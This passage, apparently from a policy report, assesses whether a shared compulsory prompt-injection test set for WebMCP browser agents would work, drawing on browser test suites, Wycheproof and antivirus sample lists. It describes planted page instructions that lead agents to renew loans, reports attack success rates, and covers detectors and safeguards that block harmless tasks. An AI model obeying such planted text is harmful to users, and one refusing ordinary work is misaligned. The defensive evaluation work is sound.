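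A grader's mistakes can change the ranking of products. If a grader catches a share T of real failures and wrongly flags a share F of clean runs, an agent with a true failure rate a has an expected measured failure rate of T × a + F × (1 − a). Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems that both fail 50% of the time and a judge that is 80% accurate on each. Because the judge makes different kinds of errors on the two, one appears to fail 60% of the time and the other 46%. This can happen in practice. Researchers found that their judges often mistook a distinctive safe response from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one.

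At the low failure rates a conformance test requires, false flags distort the result more than missed failures do. If a grader wrongly flags one clean run in 1,000, a perfect agent would have only a 0.7% chance of completing 5,000 attempts without a flag. People can correct false flags with little work by reviewing every reported failure, since there should be few. Missed failures take more work to find, because someone has to read a sample of the thousands of runs that the grader passed.

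### The same text in different agents

An item's difficulty depends on the agent. An instruction hidden in a comment in a page's code reaches an agent that reads the code, but not one that works from screenshots. An agent that follows Chrome for Developers' advice assumes every WebMCP tool can change something unless the tool's description or label says otherwise, so it would ask the user before renewing the loans.

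The result can also depend on how a product handles long tool responses. If it rejects them, it may discard the attack along with the rest of the page and pass even though its model resisted nothing. Without a limit, long responses may fill the model's memory for the task until older text drops out or its reasoning gets worse, as Chrome's engineers warn.

Testing on tidy pages would make many detectors look better than they are, because harmless clutter lowers their accuracy. Zhang and colleagues added harmless elements that resemble hiding places for attacks, such as code comments and hidden form fields, to their test pages. Average accuracy across more than 20 detection models fell from 90.2% on pages with none of these elements to 81.2% on pages with three. The models were also better at finding attacks in hidden parts of a page than in its visible text.

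Results also vary between kinds of work. VentureBeat, drawing on the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, reported no successful attacks in 200 attempts in a coding environment. In a graphical interface, attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. The same setting can also lower the attack success rate in one kind of work and raise it in another. When Claude Opus 4.8 reasoned at length before acting, the rate in Anthropic's coding tests was 7.03%, compared with 17.44% without that reasoning. In the browser tests, the rate was 31.5% with the reasoning and 17.8% without it. A conformance result should therefore record the model's settings along with the combination of browser, agent and model.

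### Testing the model, the detector or the product

A developer can test the model alone, the detector that screens what the model reads, or the finished product with its limits and confirmation boxes, and the results may differ enormously. In Anthropic's browser tests, 29.7% of attempts succeeded against Claude Mythos 5 without safeguards. With a detector on incoming text and a classifier on outgoing actions, none of 1,290 attempts succeeded. Those attempts covered 129 scenarios, with ten tries in each. Even if the repeated tries provided no extra information, the result suggests that fewer than about 2.3% of similar scenarios were vulnerable to this attacker.

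A conformance floor should apply to the whole product, but component tests are better for diagnosing failures. Shire and Kim (2026) argue in *PIDS-Bench* that a test of the full system mixes the detector's errors with the model's resistance. If the model ignores the attacks that a poor detector lets through, nobody will notice the detector's errors until the developer switches to another model.

Comparisons between companies are unreliable when they test different parts of their systems. On an external benchmark, Anthropic tested its own models without additional safeguards but tested competitors' models through public services that may have included such safeguards. According to VentureBeat, companies still had no common measure by mid-2026. Anthropic reported injection tests for four kinds of environment, OpenAI for one, and Google for none in its Gemini 3 documents.

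### Why the test needs harmless tasks

Benign controls reveal incompetent agents as well as agents that refuse legitimate work. An agent that can't finish the user's job often can't finish the attacker's either, so it may score well if it is tested only on attacks. In the *CounterSteer* evaluation, one small model completed only 13 to 15 of 56 agent tasks when it wasn't under attack, which made it a poor subject for comparing defenses.

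Benign controls also show how often a defense disrupts legitimate work. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) tested 15 injection detectors on text that agents read while they work. AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and chat tasks, includes the correct sequence of tool calls for every task. Liu ran those calls without a language model or any attack and collected 339 tool outputs from 97 tasks. Because there were no attacks, every alarm was false. Liu counted a task as blocked if the detector flagged any of its outputs, assuming that the product would then drop the text or stop and ask a person.

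| Detector | Harmless outputs flagged | Harmless tasks blocked | Injections caught when false alarms are held to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82.2% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 69.4% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 2.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 0.5% |
| JasperLS | 78.5% | 97.9% | 23.4% |

At its normal setting, PIGuard caught roughly three quarters of AgentDojo's injections, so it would have seemed quite good in a test that included no harmless messages. But it also classified the harmless message "Password updated." as an attack with complete confidence. When Liu raised the threshold until false alarms were rare, PIGuard caught almost no injections.

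The tools were simulated and real web pages are messier, so the percentages will differ in live products. The differences between detectors were fairly stable, though. Those that raised many false alarms on AgentDojo generally did so on a second benchmark of simulated customer service, where JasperLS flagged 93.1% of harmless outputs. False-alarm rates on ordinary prose did not predict rates on tool outputs; ProtectAI v2 flagged 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of emails. One detector's results also depended on how Liu labeled the source of the customer-service outputs. It flagged 85.6% of them when the label was "other" and 4.4% when it was "tool result".

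False alarms add up over a task, as failures do. If errors were independent, a detector that wrongly flags 5% of outputs would interrupt about 40% of ten-output tasks. A limit on false alarms should therefore apply to whole tasks rather than individual outputs. China's limit on refusals and the false-alarm rule in VB100, an antivirus certification, are precedents for including such a limit in the pass rule.

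The controls have to be harmless but hard to tell apart from attacks. *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (2026) tests whether an attack detector is reacting to an attack or just to a conspicuous banner. Its controls keep the banner's position, color and font but replace the malicious instruction with a harmless one of about the same length. Wording can also set off false alarms. According to *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), the guard model Granite wrongly flagged 1.77% of harmless prompts that contained one word typical of attacks, and 10.62% of those that contained three.

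Controls written specially for a test may still be too easy. Shire and Kim trained a detector that scored above 0.98 out of 1 on F1, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct. But it blocked about a third of the harmless prompts on security-related subjects that they took from public collections. They chose these prompts as a stress test, so the everyday rate should be lower. Extra training on harmless examples that looked like attacks nearly eliminated false alarms on prompts written for the benchmark, but many remained on the public prompts. A shared set should therefore take many of its controls from real shops, forums and libraries.

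How many harmless requests a system should be allowed to block depends on the danger. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 acknowledges that the model's cybersecurity safeguards will continue to block some harmless requests out of caution. That may be acceptable where a mistake could help someone attack a hospital's network, but it is harder to justify when a user wants to know what time the library opens.

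## What do browser test suites show about shared public tests?

Most of these scoring problems don't arise when testing how a browser displays a page. Competing browser makers have written and shared public tests for about twenty years, and anyone can look up the results. The WebMCP proposal comes out of this tradition, so the history of browser testing can suggest what a shared attack set could achieve and how it might go wrong.

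### From a written rule to a test page

A test for a web standard starts with a sentence in the standard. For example, when a script looks up an element that isn't on the page, the browser must return "null", meaning nothing. A tester writes a page without the element, has a script look it up, and checks that the result is null, the only correct answer. W3C's *Test Development FAQ* (2005) says that test runs should be deterministic, meaning that different testers of the same product in the same configuration should get the same results. One sentence in a standard usually needs several tests, as W3C notes in its guide for testers. In this example, a second test might look up an element that the script has just deleted.

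Browser makers keep these pages in a public collection called web-platform-tests. According to its *General Test Guidelines*, a test should be short, must not depend on outside network resources, and should make it obvious whether the browser passed. Anyone may submit a test, and reviewers check it. Chromium's *web-platform-tests* describes how Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, imports the shared tests and exports its own changes to them. The WPT Dashboard publishes results from the suite, which is meant to run daily in Chrome, Edge, Firefox and Safari.

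Browser tests and the standards they check change together. Under W3C's *Testing policy* (2019), people who change a requirement are generally expected to submit matching tests, and a test that contradicts the standard has to wait until the standard changes.

JavaScript, the programming language of web pages, has its own test suite, Ecma's *Test262*. It is meant to cover every observable behavior specified in the language standards, and by October 2017 it had more than 29,000 test files. Each test runs in a fresh environment so that leftovers from one can't affect the next. The maintainers raise the suite's version number whenever the instructions for running the tests change substantially. This helps implementers work out why a product that used to pass has started to fail, and an attack set would need version numbers for the same reason.

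### Whether anyone has to pass, and what a pass proves

W3C uses browser tests mainly to decide whether a standard is ready. The process document published by W3C (2023) requires a working group to show adequate implementation experience before its draft can become a full standard. W3C's staff consider whether independent products have implemented each feature in compatible ways. The usual evidence is a set of tests, each of which at least two products pass. W3C (2025) removed one stage from the procedure but kept these criteria. W3C doesn't require browsers to pass any tests before release, so a company can ship a feature that fails half its tests and face at most a poor score on a public page.

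A compulsory attack set would therefore be a departure from W3C's usual practice. If the set became part of the WebMCP standard, the working group would probably have to show that at least two independent agents met the requirement before the standard could advance. If the rule allowed no failures, weaknesses in the agents' models could delay all of WebMCP, including the parts that work well.

W3C also makes modest claims about what passing its tests shows. The *CSS2.1 Conformance Test Suite* (2011), which covers the language for styling pages, carries the notice "Tests are not normative". If a test conflicts with the standard, the standard prevails, and a failure may come from an error in the test. According to the FAQ, conformance testing covers only what the standard formally requires, not how well a product performs under stress. The FAQ also advises working groups not to certify products,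 because of the legal risk, and to rely on self-certification if they want a certification scheme.

Under W3C's *Test suites licenses*, a company may alter the tests for its own development work, but it may claim a pass only on the unaltered tests, and it needs a special license to use a subset. A similar rule would suit an attack set well, because it would bar an agent maker from dropping the attacks its product fails and advertising a perfect score on the rest.

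In late 2010, Microsoft promoted early results from W3C's unfinished test suite for HTML5, the new version of the web page language, and the press reported that Internet Explorer 9 had beaten its rivals. Earlier that year, W3C's *How do we test a Web browser?* had warned readers not to conclude much from a suite with only 97 approved tests. Stachowiak (2010), writing from Apple, called it "extremely silly" to publish unverified results from such an incomplete suite without a big warning. Dubost (2010), at Opera, proposed a notice saying that a product could claim conformance only to a particular version of the suite. W3C then added a warning that the results were unstable, as CIO's *No HTML5 crown for IE9 yet, W3C says* reported.

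Microsoft submitted 2,853 tests to W3C across several standards, according to a company statement quoted in gHacks' *IE9 Scrubs up well against the HTML5 Competition*. A company naturally writes tests for the features it has just built. O'Callahan (2012), a Mozilla developer, complained that Microsoft tended to publish only tests that Internet Explorer passed, and wanted suites with many tests from several companies and from web authors. Contributions to an attack set could be biased in the same way, since the attacks a company knows best are often those it has already dealt with.

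### Acid3 and the race to 100

Acid3, which Ian Hickson wrote in 2008, was a web page that tested a selection of features and gave a browser a score from 0 to 100. The developers of Opera and of WebKit, the engine inside Apple's Safari, raced to reach 100 first. That April, Baron (2008) of Mozilla wrote in *Teaching to the test* that it wasn't clear who had won or what the rules had been.

Baron thought browsers' scores from before their developers had seen the test's checks were more revealing. The earliest evidence he could find of a browser team knowing about Acid3's checks was a bug report from April 2007. Of the browsers current at about that time, Firefox scored 52 or 53, Opera 46, Safari 39 and Internet Explorer 12. Baron worked on Firefox and had an obvious reason to prefer those figures, but his argument is sound, because later scores reflect preparation for a famous test as well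 as a team's ordinary work on standards.

Baron also objected that somebody had to decide which standards counted and how much. Every check in Acid3 had to be one that Firefox or Safari failed at the time, which lowered those two browsers' scores by design. Still, he saw value in fixing the faults it exposed, because web authors can rely on a feature only when all browsers support it.

Firefox eventually reached 97 on Acid3 and stayed there. *Mythbusting* (Limi) defended the decision not to pursue the last three points in Firefox 4. *The Acid3 Problem* (van Kesteren, 2011) credited the test with helping browser makers agree on useful features such as fonts, but explained that it also checked obscure details and two controversial features. The standards were also changing, and van Kesteren and his colleagues wanted to simplify some of the behavior Acid3 checked, including how browsers report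 certain errors. A browser that adopted the simpler behavior could have lost points.

In another post that September, van Kesteren (2011) announced that he and Håkon Wium Lie had disabled the parts of Acid3 that the standards might contradict. Firefox 4's score rose from 97 to 100 without any change to the browser. The revision was possible because people close to the standards could edit the test and explain their edits. The WebMCP proposal names nobody who could make and explain such a change when an attack becomes outdated.

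### SunSpider and the suspiciously fast browser

SunSpider was a public speed test for JavaScript from the WebKit project. In November 2010, Rob Sayre of Mozilla noticed that Internet Explorer 9 finished one part of it, an arithmetic test called math-cordic, in about 1 millisecond, while rival browsers took about 10 (Softpedia, 2010). Sayre then made small changes to the test's code that should have had almost no effect on its speed. Internet Explorer ran the altered versions about 20 times more slowly, according to SlashGear's *IE9 SunSpider Oddness Prompts Microsoft Benchmark-Gaming Rumors*. Some people suspected that Microsoft had programmed the browser to recognize the test.

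Microsoft denied it in a reply quoted by LiveSide, saying that the behavior was neither a "special case optimization" for any benchmark nor a bug. Its new JavaScript engine looked for code that had no effect on the result and skipped it, a standard technique called dead code elimination. A reader commenting on OSnews' *Internet Explorer 9 Is Not Cheating on SunSpider Benchmark* thought the technique was simply fragile, so that a trivial edit stopped the engine from detecting that the code was useless.

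The published timings fit either explanation. They show that the 1-millisecond result was a poor guide to the browser's speed on even slightly different code, which a buyer would want to know whatever Microsoft intended. Sayre's method would work on agents too. A tester could reword a stored attack, or move it from one visitor comment to another, then check whether the agent still resists it.

### Interop and the limits of a high score

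Interop is the best-organized use of public browser tests today. Apple, Google, Microsoft, Mozilla and the software consultancy Igalia run it each year. The group invites proposals for features that work differently, or not at all, in some browsers. A proposal needs a stable specification, no outstanding objections from browser makers and a good set of tests, according to web.dev's *Make your proposals for Interop 2026* (2025). The group then weighs developers' priorities against how much work its members can take on, and tracks each browser's pass rate on the chosen tests through the year.

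Mozilla's *Launching Interop 2026* (2026) reports that Firefox rose from 46 to 99 in the 2025 round, while Chrome also finished on 99 and Edge and Safari on 98. The four browsers' combined score rose from 25 to 95. That is lower than any single browser's score, and about what one would expect if a test counted only when all four browsers passed it and the few remaining failures fell on different tests. Web developers care most about the combined score because they need a feature to work for every visitor.

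Even so, Mozilla's engineers found that a browser could score well on two of the features, the Navigation API and CSS Anchor Positioning, and still behave differently from other browsers. Some tests were missing, and others contradicted the standard, usually because somebody had written them to match what one browser already did. Mozilla delayed the features in Firefox while it reported the faults, and the standards became clearer and the tests better. A high score didn't guarantee the behavior the tests were meant to secure, even though the companies were cooperating and had a written standard to consult.

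For 2026 the group received more than 150 proposals and combined 33 of them into 20 focus areas. It carried over some features from 2025 because corrections to their tests and standards had come too late to count. It also set up four investigations, which Interop uses for important subjects it can't yet test properly. The image format JPEG XL became an investigation because it had few shared browser tests, even though existing decoders had more comprehensive suites of their own. By these criteria, resistance to prompt injection would be an investigation rather than a scored area, at least until the WebMCP group settles what a correct response is.

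### Project Wycheproof

Browser tests mostly look for incompatibility, but public tests can also look for known attacks. *Project Wycheproof* (Bleichenbacher and Duong, 2016) announced more than 80 such tests for cryptographic libraries, the shared code that programs use to encrypt data and check digital signatures. The tests had already uncovered over 40 security bugs. In some widely used libraries, the bugs let the testers recover the private key, the secret on which security depends. Google's cryptographers had surveyed decades of research and turned most of the known attacks into tests, so that a programmer could check a library without reading hundreds of papers. They wanted an achievable goal, so they named the project after Mount Wycheproof, supposedly the smallest mountain in the world.

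Most of the collection now consists of test vectors, which pair an input with the result a correct library should give. A short program feeds in each input and compares the library's output with the expected one. Some vectors are valid inputs that the library must accept, so they serve as benign controls. According to Trail of Bits' *wycheproof*, a few are marked "acceptable", so not every input has a single required answer.

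In July 2024, an intern at the security firm Trail of Bits ran the Wycheproof test vectors against elliptic, a JavaScript library with over 10 million downloads a week. Trail of Bits' *We found cryptography bugs in the elliptic library using Wycheproof* (2025) describes five vulnerabilities this work found. Three were minor, and the other two show why stored tests suit cryptography well.

One bug involved a number *s* inside a signature. The American standard requires a library to reject the signature unless 0 ≤ *s* < *n*, where *n* is a constant of the signature scheme, but the elliptic library didn't check this. The later arithmetic depends only on the remainder when *s* is divided by *n*. An attacker with one genuine signature could therefore add *n* to *s* to produce a second signature for the same message that elliptic would accept. The maintainers fixed the bug with a single comparison,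 which they merged on the day they received the private report.

The other flaw made the library reject valid signatures. Before checking a signature, the library has to cut the last 64 bits from a 256-bit fingerprint of the message, leaving 192. Elliptic first converted the fingerprint to a number, which dropped any zeros at the front. If the fingerprint began with 32 zero bits, Elliptic treated it as 224 bits long, cut only 32 bits and compared the wrong value. This happens for about one message in 4.3 billion, so random testing would almost never find it, but a stored test vector finds it on every run. The maintainers had still not fixed it in November 2025.

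The vectors can't help a library whose developers don't run them. C2SP's *Wycheproof*, the current guide from the community that maintains the collection, urges projects to run the vectors on every change to their code, because outside testers find a flaw only after the project has accepted the faulty code and perhaps released it. The best argument in this history for making a shared set compulsory is that the vectors already find serious flaws with little effort, and a requirement would extend that benefit to projects that don't use them. But Bleichenbacher and Duong cautioned that a pass shows only that a library is "not vulnerable to the attacks that Project Wycheproof tries to detect".

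### How far the comparison holds for agents

An attack on an agent can closely resemble a Wycheproof vector. For example, a program can score an attack from the library much as it scores a vector. The differences come from what underlies each test.

| | Browser test | Wycheproof vector | Attack on an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the right answer | A written standard | Mathematics and a written standard | The test's author, working from the user's task |
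| Result of repeating the test | Normally the same | Normally the same | May change |
| Effect of a typical repair | Corrects the behavior | Stops every input of that kind | May stop only similar wordings |
| Someone looking for gaps | No | Yes | Yes |

The variation between runs is the easiest difference to handle, since a tester can repeat each item and measure how often the agent passes. Browser test results can also vary between runs, and the maintainers of web-platform-tests were already using stability checks in 2017, according to W3C's *The web-platform-tests Project* (2017).

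The lack of a written requirement causes more trouble. When two companies disagree about a browser test, they can read the standard and correct the error. Under the WebMCP proposal, the attacks themselves would be the requirement, so a company that thought an attack was unfair would have no separate standard to cite. A written requirement is also hard to draft. "Never follow instructions found on a web page" would stop an agent from filling in a form according to the directions printed beside it. The group could write narrower rules, such as one against using a tool to change anything unless the user's request calls for that change. The attacks would then be examples of a rule, and people could correct a bad example without weakening the rule.

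The range of inputs a repair covers matters most. Once elliptic compares *s* with *n*, it rejects every oversized value, including those that no test contains. A developer who trains a model to ignore the comment about renewing loans has no such comparison to add, and can't know from that one test how the model will treat a differently worded request. The exception is a repair outside the model, such as having the browser ask the user before every renewal. The wording of the comment then no longer matters much, and the product behaves more like a corrected cryptographic library.

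This also explains why a public list can still be useful when there are attackers. They can read Wycheproof as easily as developers can, but if a library has properly fixed the listed flaws, they gain little from it and must find a new weakness. By contrast, an attacker who reads a public set of prompt injections may only need to rephrase one. Browser suites offer no evidence of how much protection would remain against rephrased attacks, because people who build ordinary web pages have no reason to look for layouts the tests missed.

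Some of WebMCP's security rules can be tested the way browser features are. The specification defines the correct result for the schema checks and for the limits on which sites may see a page's tools, so anyone could write ordinary test pages for them that don't involve a language model.

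## What does the sharing of malware samples show?

Antivirus companies face opponents who look for gaps. They have exchanged samples of malware (viruses, worms and other harmful software) for more than 30 years. For much of that time, a shared list determined which samples a product had to detect to earn a well-known certificate. That list is the closest historical precedent for the WebMCP proposal.

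### From exact signatures to behavior

A signature is a pattern that a scanner uses to recognize malware that somebody has already analyzed. The simplest kind is a hash, a short value computed from every byte of a file. The scanner computes each file's hash and looks it up in a list of hashes of known malware. This almost never causes a false alarm, but changing a single byte changes the hash, so the altered file no longer matches the list even if it does the same damage. A signature can also be a sequence of bytes from the harmful part of the program, which still matches if other parts of the file change, but not if the sequence itself does.

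Malware writers exploit this constantly. *The WildList Is Dead, Long Live the WildList!* (Marx and Dessmann, 2007) explains that they change a few bytes, or compress or encrypt the program so that it unpacks itself only when it runs. According to Virus Bulletin's *VB100 FAQs*, repackaging can give one piece of malware a million forms.

Vendors responded with broader rules. In *The WildList* (1999), the antivirus researcher Vesselin Bontchev described a Network Associates scanner that recognized whole families of macro viruses, which live in office documents. It could remove a new variant without the company having received a sample, but it could no longer identify the exact variant. Other products use heuristics, which are rules that flag suspicious features rather than known code. Behavior detection monitors a program as it runs, by which point a repackaged program has had to unpack itself.

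Defenses for agents vary in much the same way. A filter that matches the words of a stored injection resembles a hash check, and a classifier trained on many injections resembles a heuristic. A check on the agent's tool calls is closer to behavior detection. If the user asked only for the library's opening hours, an attempt to renew loans is suspicious no matter how the planted comment was worded.

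### The test file that isn't malware

Anyone can check that a virus scanner is running by giving it the EICAR test file, a small harmless file that scanners treat as a virus. Two European antivirus research groups developed it so that people wouldn't need to test with real malware, according to EICAR's *Download Anti Malware Testfile*. The file displays a short message when run on an old enough operating system. Webroot points out that changing the message makes the file invalid, and a scanner should then ignore it.

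The file therefore tests only whether a product detects one agreed string. The Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), whose members include antivirus companies and testing laboratories, has had to explain this repeatedly. AMTSO's *Use and Misuse of Test Files in Anti-Malware Testing* (2018) distinguishes between using the file to check an installation and using it as a limited test tool, and notes that detecting it is "neither mandatory nor universal".

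Agents could use something like the EICAR file. If the industry agreed on one harmless sentence that every injection filter should flag, a developer could place it in a tool's output to confirm that the filter was on and read that kind of text. But if every company had memorized the items in a shared attack set, a buyer would learn little more from it than from the EICAR file, even though it would look like a much more demanding test.

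### How a virus got onto the WildList

The antivirus researcher Joe Wells founded the WildList in July 1993, according to Kaspersky. Wells had noticed that only a small share of the thousands of existing viruses were infecting people's computers, or were "in the wild", and he wanted to know which ones. The February issue in Virus Bulletin's *The WildList* (1995) accepted a report only if the participant had received and identified a sample. The list dropped any virus that nobody had reported for over a year.

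Most reporters worked for antivirus companies. One of them explained on the website of the security company Cyren that a sample had to come from a real customer and be able to copy itself, and that at least two reporters had to submit it. A virus that only one reporter submitted went into a second part of the list, which certification tests ignored. Bontchev thought the separation was sensible because it kept out flukes. The separation also made it harder for a company to add a rare virus that only its own product could detect.

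Virus Bulletin, a publication and testing company, based its VB100 certificate on the list. The original rule, set out in its *VB100 Procedures*, required a product to detect every listed sample in all three rounds of testing and raise no false alarms on a collection of clean files. If the W3C group took "protect against at least the attacks in that dataset" literally, it would be setting the same detection requirement, but without the test for false alarms.

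### Small, late and dependent on volunteers

By 2007 the list had fallen far behind new malware. Marx and Dessmann, of the testing company AV-Test, calculated that it had gained an average of 13 samples a month since October 1995. Their laboratory was receiving about 225,000 new malware files a month. That comparison exaggerates the gap, because many of those files were variants of the same malware. But the list also excluded anything that couldn't copy itself. Trojan horses, which usually can't, made up 83% of new malware in the first half of 2007, according to one security company.

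The list usually came out about 40 days after the month it covered. Some testers used an edition that was three months old, to give companies time to add the samples. A product could therefore earn a certificate by detecting malware that had been spreading five months earlier.

Reporting was unreliable too. The May 2007 edition named 84 reporters, of whom only 11 had reported anything. Bontchev had a rare chance to measure how much the system missed, because one virus, Groov, uploaded a file to his employer's server each time it spread. The server received several hundred thousand uploads, from which he inferred that tens of thousands of machines were infected. In the same period he received only two reports of Groov that included the sample needed to qualify for the list.

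Customers mostly reported the viruses their software couldn't handle. The antivirus developer Alan Solomon once released a version of his product that could no longer remove Cascade, a virus that seemed to have died out. Reports of Cascade immediately came in. It had still been spreading, but nobody had mentioned it because every popular product removed it without trouble. Whoever maintains an attack set for agents could make the same mistake. If an injection stops appearing in incident reports, attackers may have abandoned it, or agents may be resisting it so well that nobody notices. In the second case, deleting it from the set would mean that new models are no longer tested against an attack still in use.

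Companies also had a reason not to report malware their products missed, since they could lose the certificate if it was listed. Marx and Dessmann suggested that companies might be withholding samples for this reason, but called it speculation. Bontchev had some evidence for it. A virus called ColdApe emailed the editor of Virus Bulletin whenever it spread, so by December 1998 the editor knew of hundreds of infected sites. Many of the victims were customers of large antivirus companies, yet none of those companies had reported ColdApe to the list.

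In *The Anti-Malware Certification Problem*, Seltzer (2008) instead complained about old entries. That April's list included two Windows 95 viruses, which almost certainly wouldn't run on Windows XP or Vista, the systems companies were by then certifying products for. A product could still lose its certificate for missing one of them. Good general detection of the Storm worm, the main outbreak of those years, didn't help a product in the test, because Storm didn't seem to be on the list.

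However, age alone was a poor reason to remove an entry. Marx and Dessmann wanted to keep old email worms such as Netsky because infected computers were still sending out thousands of copies. Planted instructions could persist too. If a product review on a shop's page contains them, every new agent that visits the page will read them until somebody deletes the review.

Bontchev advised treating a product as unsatisfactory if it failed to detect the listed viruses, but as only "worth considering" if it detected them all. The same advice applies to any minimum conformance test. He also described a drawback of giving the list too much authority. One major company had announced that it would concentrate on the few hundred listed viruses and treat the tens of thousands of others as secondary.

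### How VB100 changed

The testers changed both the samples and the pass mark. From August 2011, an Extended WildList included malware that couldn't copy itself, which removed the most serious restriction on the samples. Virus Bulletin's *VB100 certification report* (2018) shows that by October 2018 a product could pass while missing up to 0.5% of the samples and blocking up to 0.01% of the legitimate files. According to its *VB100 methodology*, Virus Bulletin dropped the all-or-nothing rule to better reflect real-world use, and expected the new limits to allow 12 to 16 misses and 9 or 10 false alarms.

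In late 2018, Virus Bulletin (2018) tested 29 products on 3,091 WildList samples and on 976 other recent samples, which it called the Diversity Test. Twenty-eight products scored 100.0% on the WildList, and the other scored 99.8%. Two of the 28 detected only 65% and 41% of the Diversity samples. The WildList had reached saturation, meaning that nearly every product passed it, so its scores did not reveal that these two products were much weaker than the rest.

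The other 27 products each detected at least 98% of the Diversity samples, so for most products a good score on the list went with good detection of other malware. But those samples were also recent malware that companies might already have received, so they are weak evidence of how well the products would detect attacks nobody had seen. Five of the 29 products raised at least one false alarm, which alone would have disqualified them from the certificate under the original rule.

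Virus Bulletin later stopped using a public list. Version 1.2 of its *VB100 Methodology* still used the WildList but named AMTSO's Real Time Threat List as a fallback. According to AV-Comparatives' *Certification Tests*, this is a live collection of samples from around the world, which AMTSO manages and secures. Testers can draw fresh samples from it without the WildList's long wait for a monthly edition. Version 1.3 doesn't mention the WildList and describes a set of malware that testers had recently seen in the wild. Version 1.4 replaced the single pass mark with grades.

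| VB100 rule | Malware samples | Detection needed to pass | False alarms allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | WildList | 100% | None |
| Version 1.1, in use by October 2018 | WildList | 99.5% | 0.01% |
| Version 1.3 | Recently seen malware | 99.5% | 0.05% |
| Version 1.4 | Recently seen malware | 75%, with 99.5% for the top grade | 0.05% |
| Current | Malware that changes from test to test | 75% | 0.05% |

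The 100% and 75% figures measure different things, so the fall between them doesn't show a collapse in standards. The current samples include less common malware, and VB100 covers only static detection, in which the product inspects a file without running it. A product that misses a repackaged file at this stage may stop it later by monitoring its behavior. The limit on false alarms has stayed strict throughout, at no more than 50 in 100,000 files. Most of the injection detectors that Liu tested on harmless tool outputs had far higher false alarm rates.

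The 2026 VB100 series uses version 1.7 of the method. Virus Bulletin (2025) describes participation as voluntary and paid, with a test every quarter. Companies can't see the samples in advance. Afterward they learn which ones their products missed, have at least a week to dispute the results, and can ask for copies of the samples. According to Virus Bulletin's *VB100 for vendors*, a product may fail one test and keep its certificate if it passes the next. The same rule would suit AI agents, since an honest developer's agent may fail once through bad luck or a faulty model update.

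### VirusTotal and the free riders

VirusTotal is a website that runs dozens of antivirus products on any file a visitor uploads and shows what each one found. When a product misses a file that others detect, VirusTotal can send the file to the company that makes the product. Companies can also subscribe to receive files and results automatically. If enough companies contribute, the exchange gives each participant a far larger collection of files than it could gather alone.

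By 2016 some security companies weren't contributing to VirusTotal. Established companies had complained that newer competitors were building VirusTotal's results into their products while running advertisements that mocked traditional antivirus software, according to Softpedia's *VirusTotal Adds Support for CrowdStrike and Invincea Scanners*. On 4 May VirusTotal (2016) began requiring any company that wanted other products' results through the automatic service to put its own scanner on the public site. New scanners also needed a certificate or independent review that met AMTSO's practices. CrowdStrike, one of the newer companies, soon joined both AMTSO and VirusTotal.

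The rule applied to verdicts (whether each product considers a file malicious) and did not affect access to the files themselves. Palo Alto Networks (2016) told its customers that it would still receive every sample and did not rely on VirusTotal or any other outside service for verdicts. This distinction would be useful for a shared attack set. Small developers could receive the attacks without contributing anything, because their users would benefit. Companies that want to see how rival agents responded would have to share their own agents' results.

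AMTSO later advised services like VirusTotal to ask for a certificate before including a new detection product. Its *Recommendations when including detection technologies in multi-scanner services* says the tester should confirm that the certification test didn't use the service's own samples. Otherwise a company could qualify by copying results the service had already given it.

### How a false label spreads

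A Kaspersky experiment showed that antivirus companies were copying one another's verdicts, including wrong ones. A German computer magazine had tried the idea first. It asked Kaspersky to add a false detection for one clean file, then uploaded the file to VirusTotal. Some months later, more than 20 scanners flagged it as malware.

Securelist's *On the way to better testing* describes how Kaspersky repeated the test with 20 harmless programs. Kaspersky programmed its own scanner to report ten of them as malicious and uploaded all 20 to VirusTotal several times over the next few days. Ten days after the start, other companies' products were flagging all ten, and up to 14 companies flagged the same file. Kaspersky blamed cheap tests that used hundreds of thousands of unchecked samples. A tester with no time to examine each file would count it as malware if several scanners did, so a company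 that correctly called it clean scored lower.

Kaspersky's competitor ESET agreed that the problem existed but disputed the demonstration. In WeLiveSecurity's *Kaspersky Virus Total and Unacceptable Shortcuts* (2010), ESET's researchers pointed out that several companies had flagged only one or two of the files, and that at least one had merely called them suspicious. Some products might have flagged the files independently. At least two later flagged a trivial program made with the same compiler (the tool that turns source code into a working program), which suggests that they had learned to distrust the compiler's output. Kaspersky itself conceded that aggressive heuristics probably explained some cases, so the figure of 14 is an upper limit on direct copying.

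ESET's remedy was to have somebody examine each sample before adding it. The two companies then published a joint statement on Securelist, *Cascading false positives*, which recommended small, properly checked sample sets and tests that let the malware run.

The custodian of an attack set would make the equivalent error by accepting a text as an injection because several detectors flag it. The detectors may share training data and therefore make the same mistakes. If a harmless notice such as "please confirm your address before ordering" entered a compulsory set this way, every conforming agent would have to treat it as an attack. The custodian could prevent this by accepting an item only after somebody had tried it on an agent and seen the agent do what the attacker wanted.

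### A compulsory list with deadlines

VB100 has always been voluntary, but the US government's growing catalog of known exploited vulnerabilities is compulsory for some organizations. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) created the catalog in November 2021, along with a directive that requires federal civilian agencies to fix each listed flaw by a due date. A flaw qualifies because attackers are using it, much as a virus had to be in the wild to reach the WildList. CISA (2021) strongly recommended that businesses and state and local governments prioritize the same flaws, but couldn't require it.

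In early December 2026, 0dayNews' *CISA KEV Remediation Deadlines* counted 1,814 entries with due dates, 75 of which had fallen due in the previous 60 days. The 2021 directive made agencies report their progress but didn't penalize those that missed a deadline, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*.

The catalog seems to speed up repairs. CISA reported in 2023 that federal agencies fixed listed flaws an average of nine days sooner than unlisted ones, and 36 days sooner when the affected system faced the internet. Bitsight, a company that scans organizations' systems from outside, estimated in 2024 that organizations of all kinds took a median of 174 days to fix a listed flaw and 621 days to fix an unlisted one. Neither comparison isolates the effect of the list, because flaws that attackers are exploiting would be fixed faster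 anyway. Bitsight's figures also show that a well-publicized flaw can stay open for months where nobody enforces the deadline.

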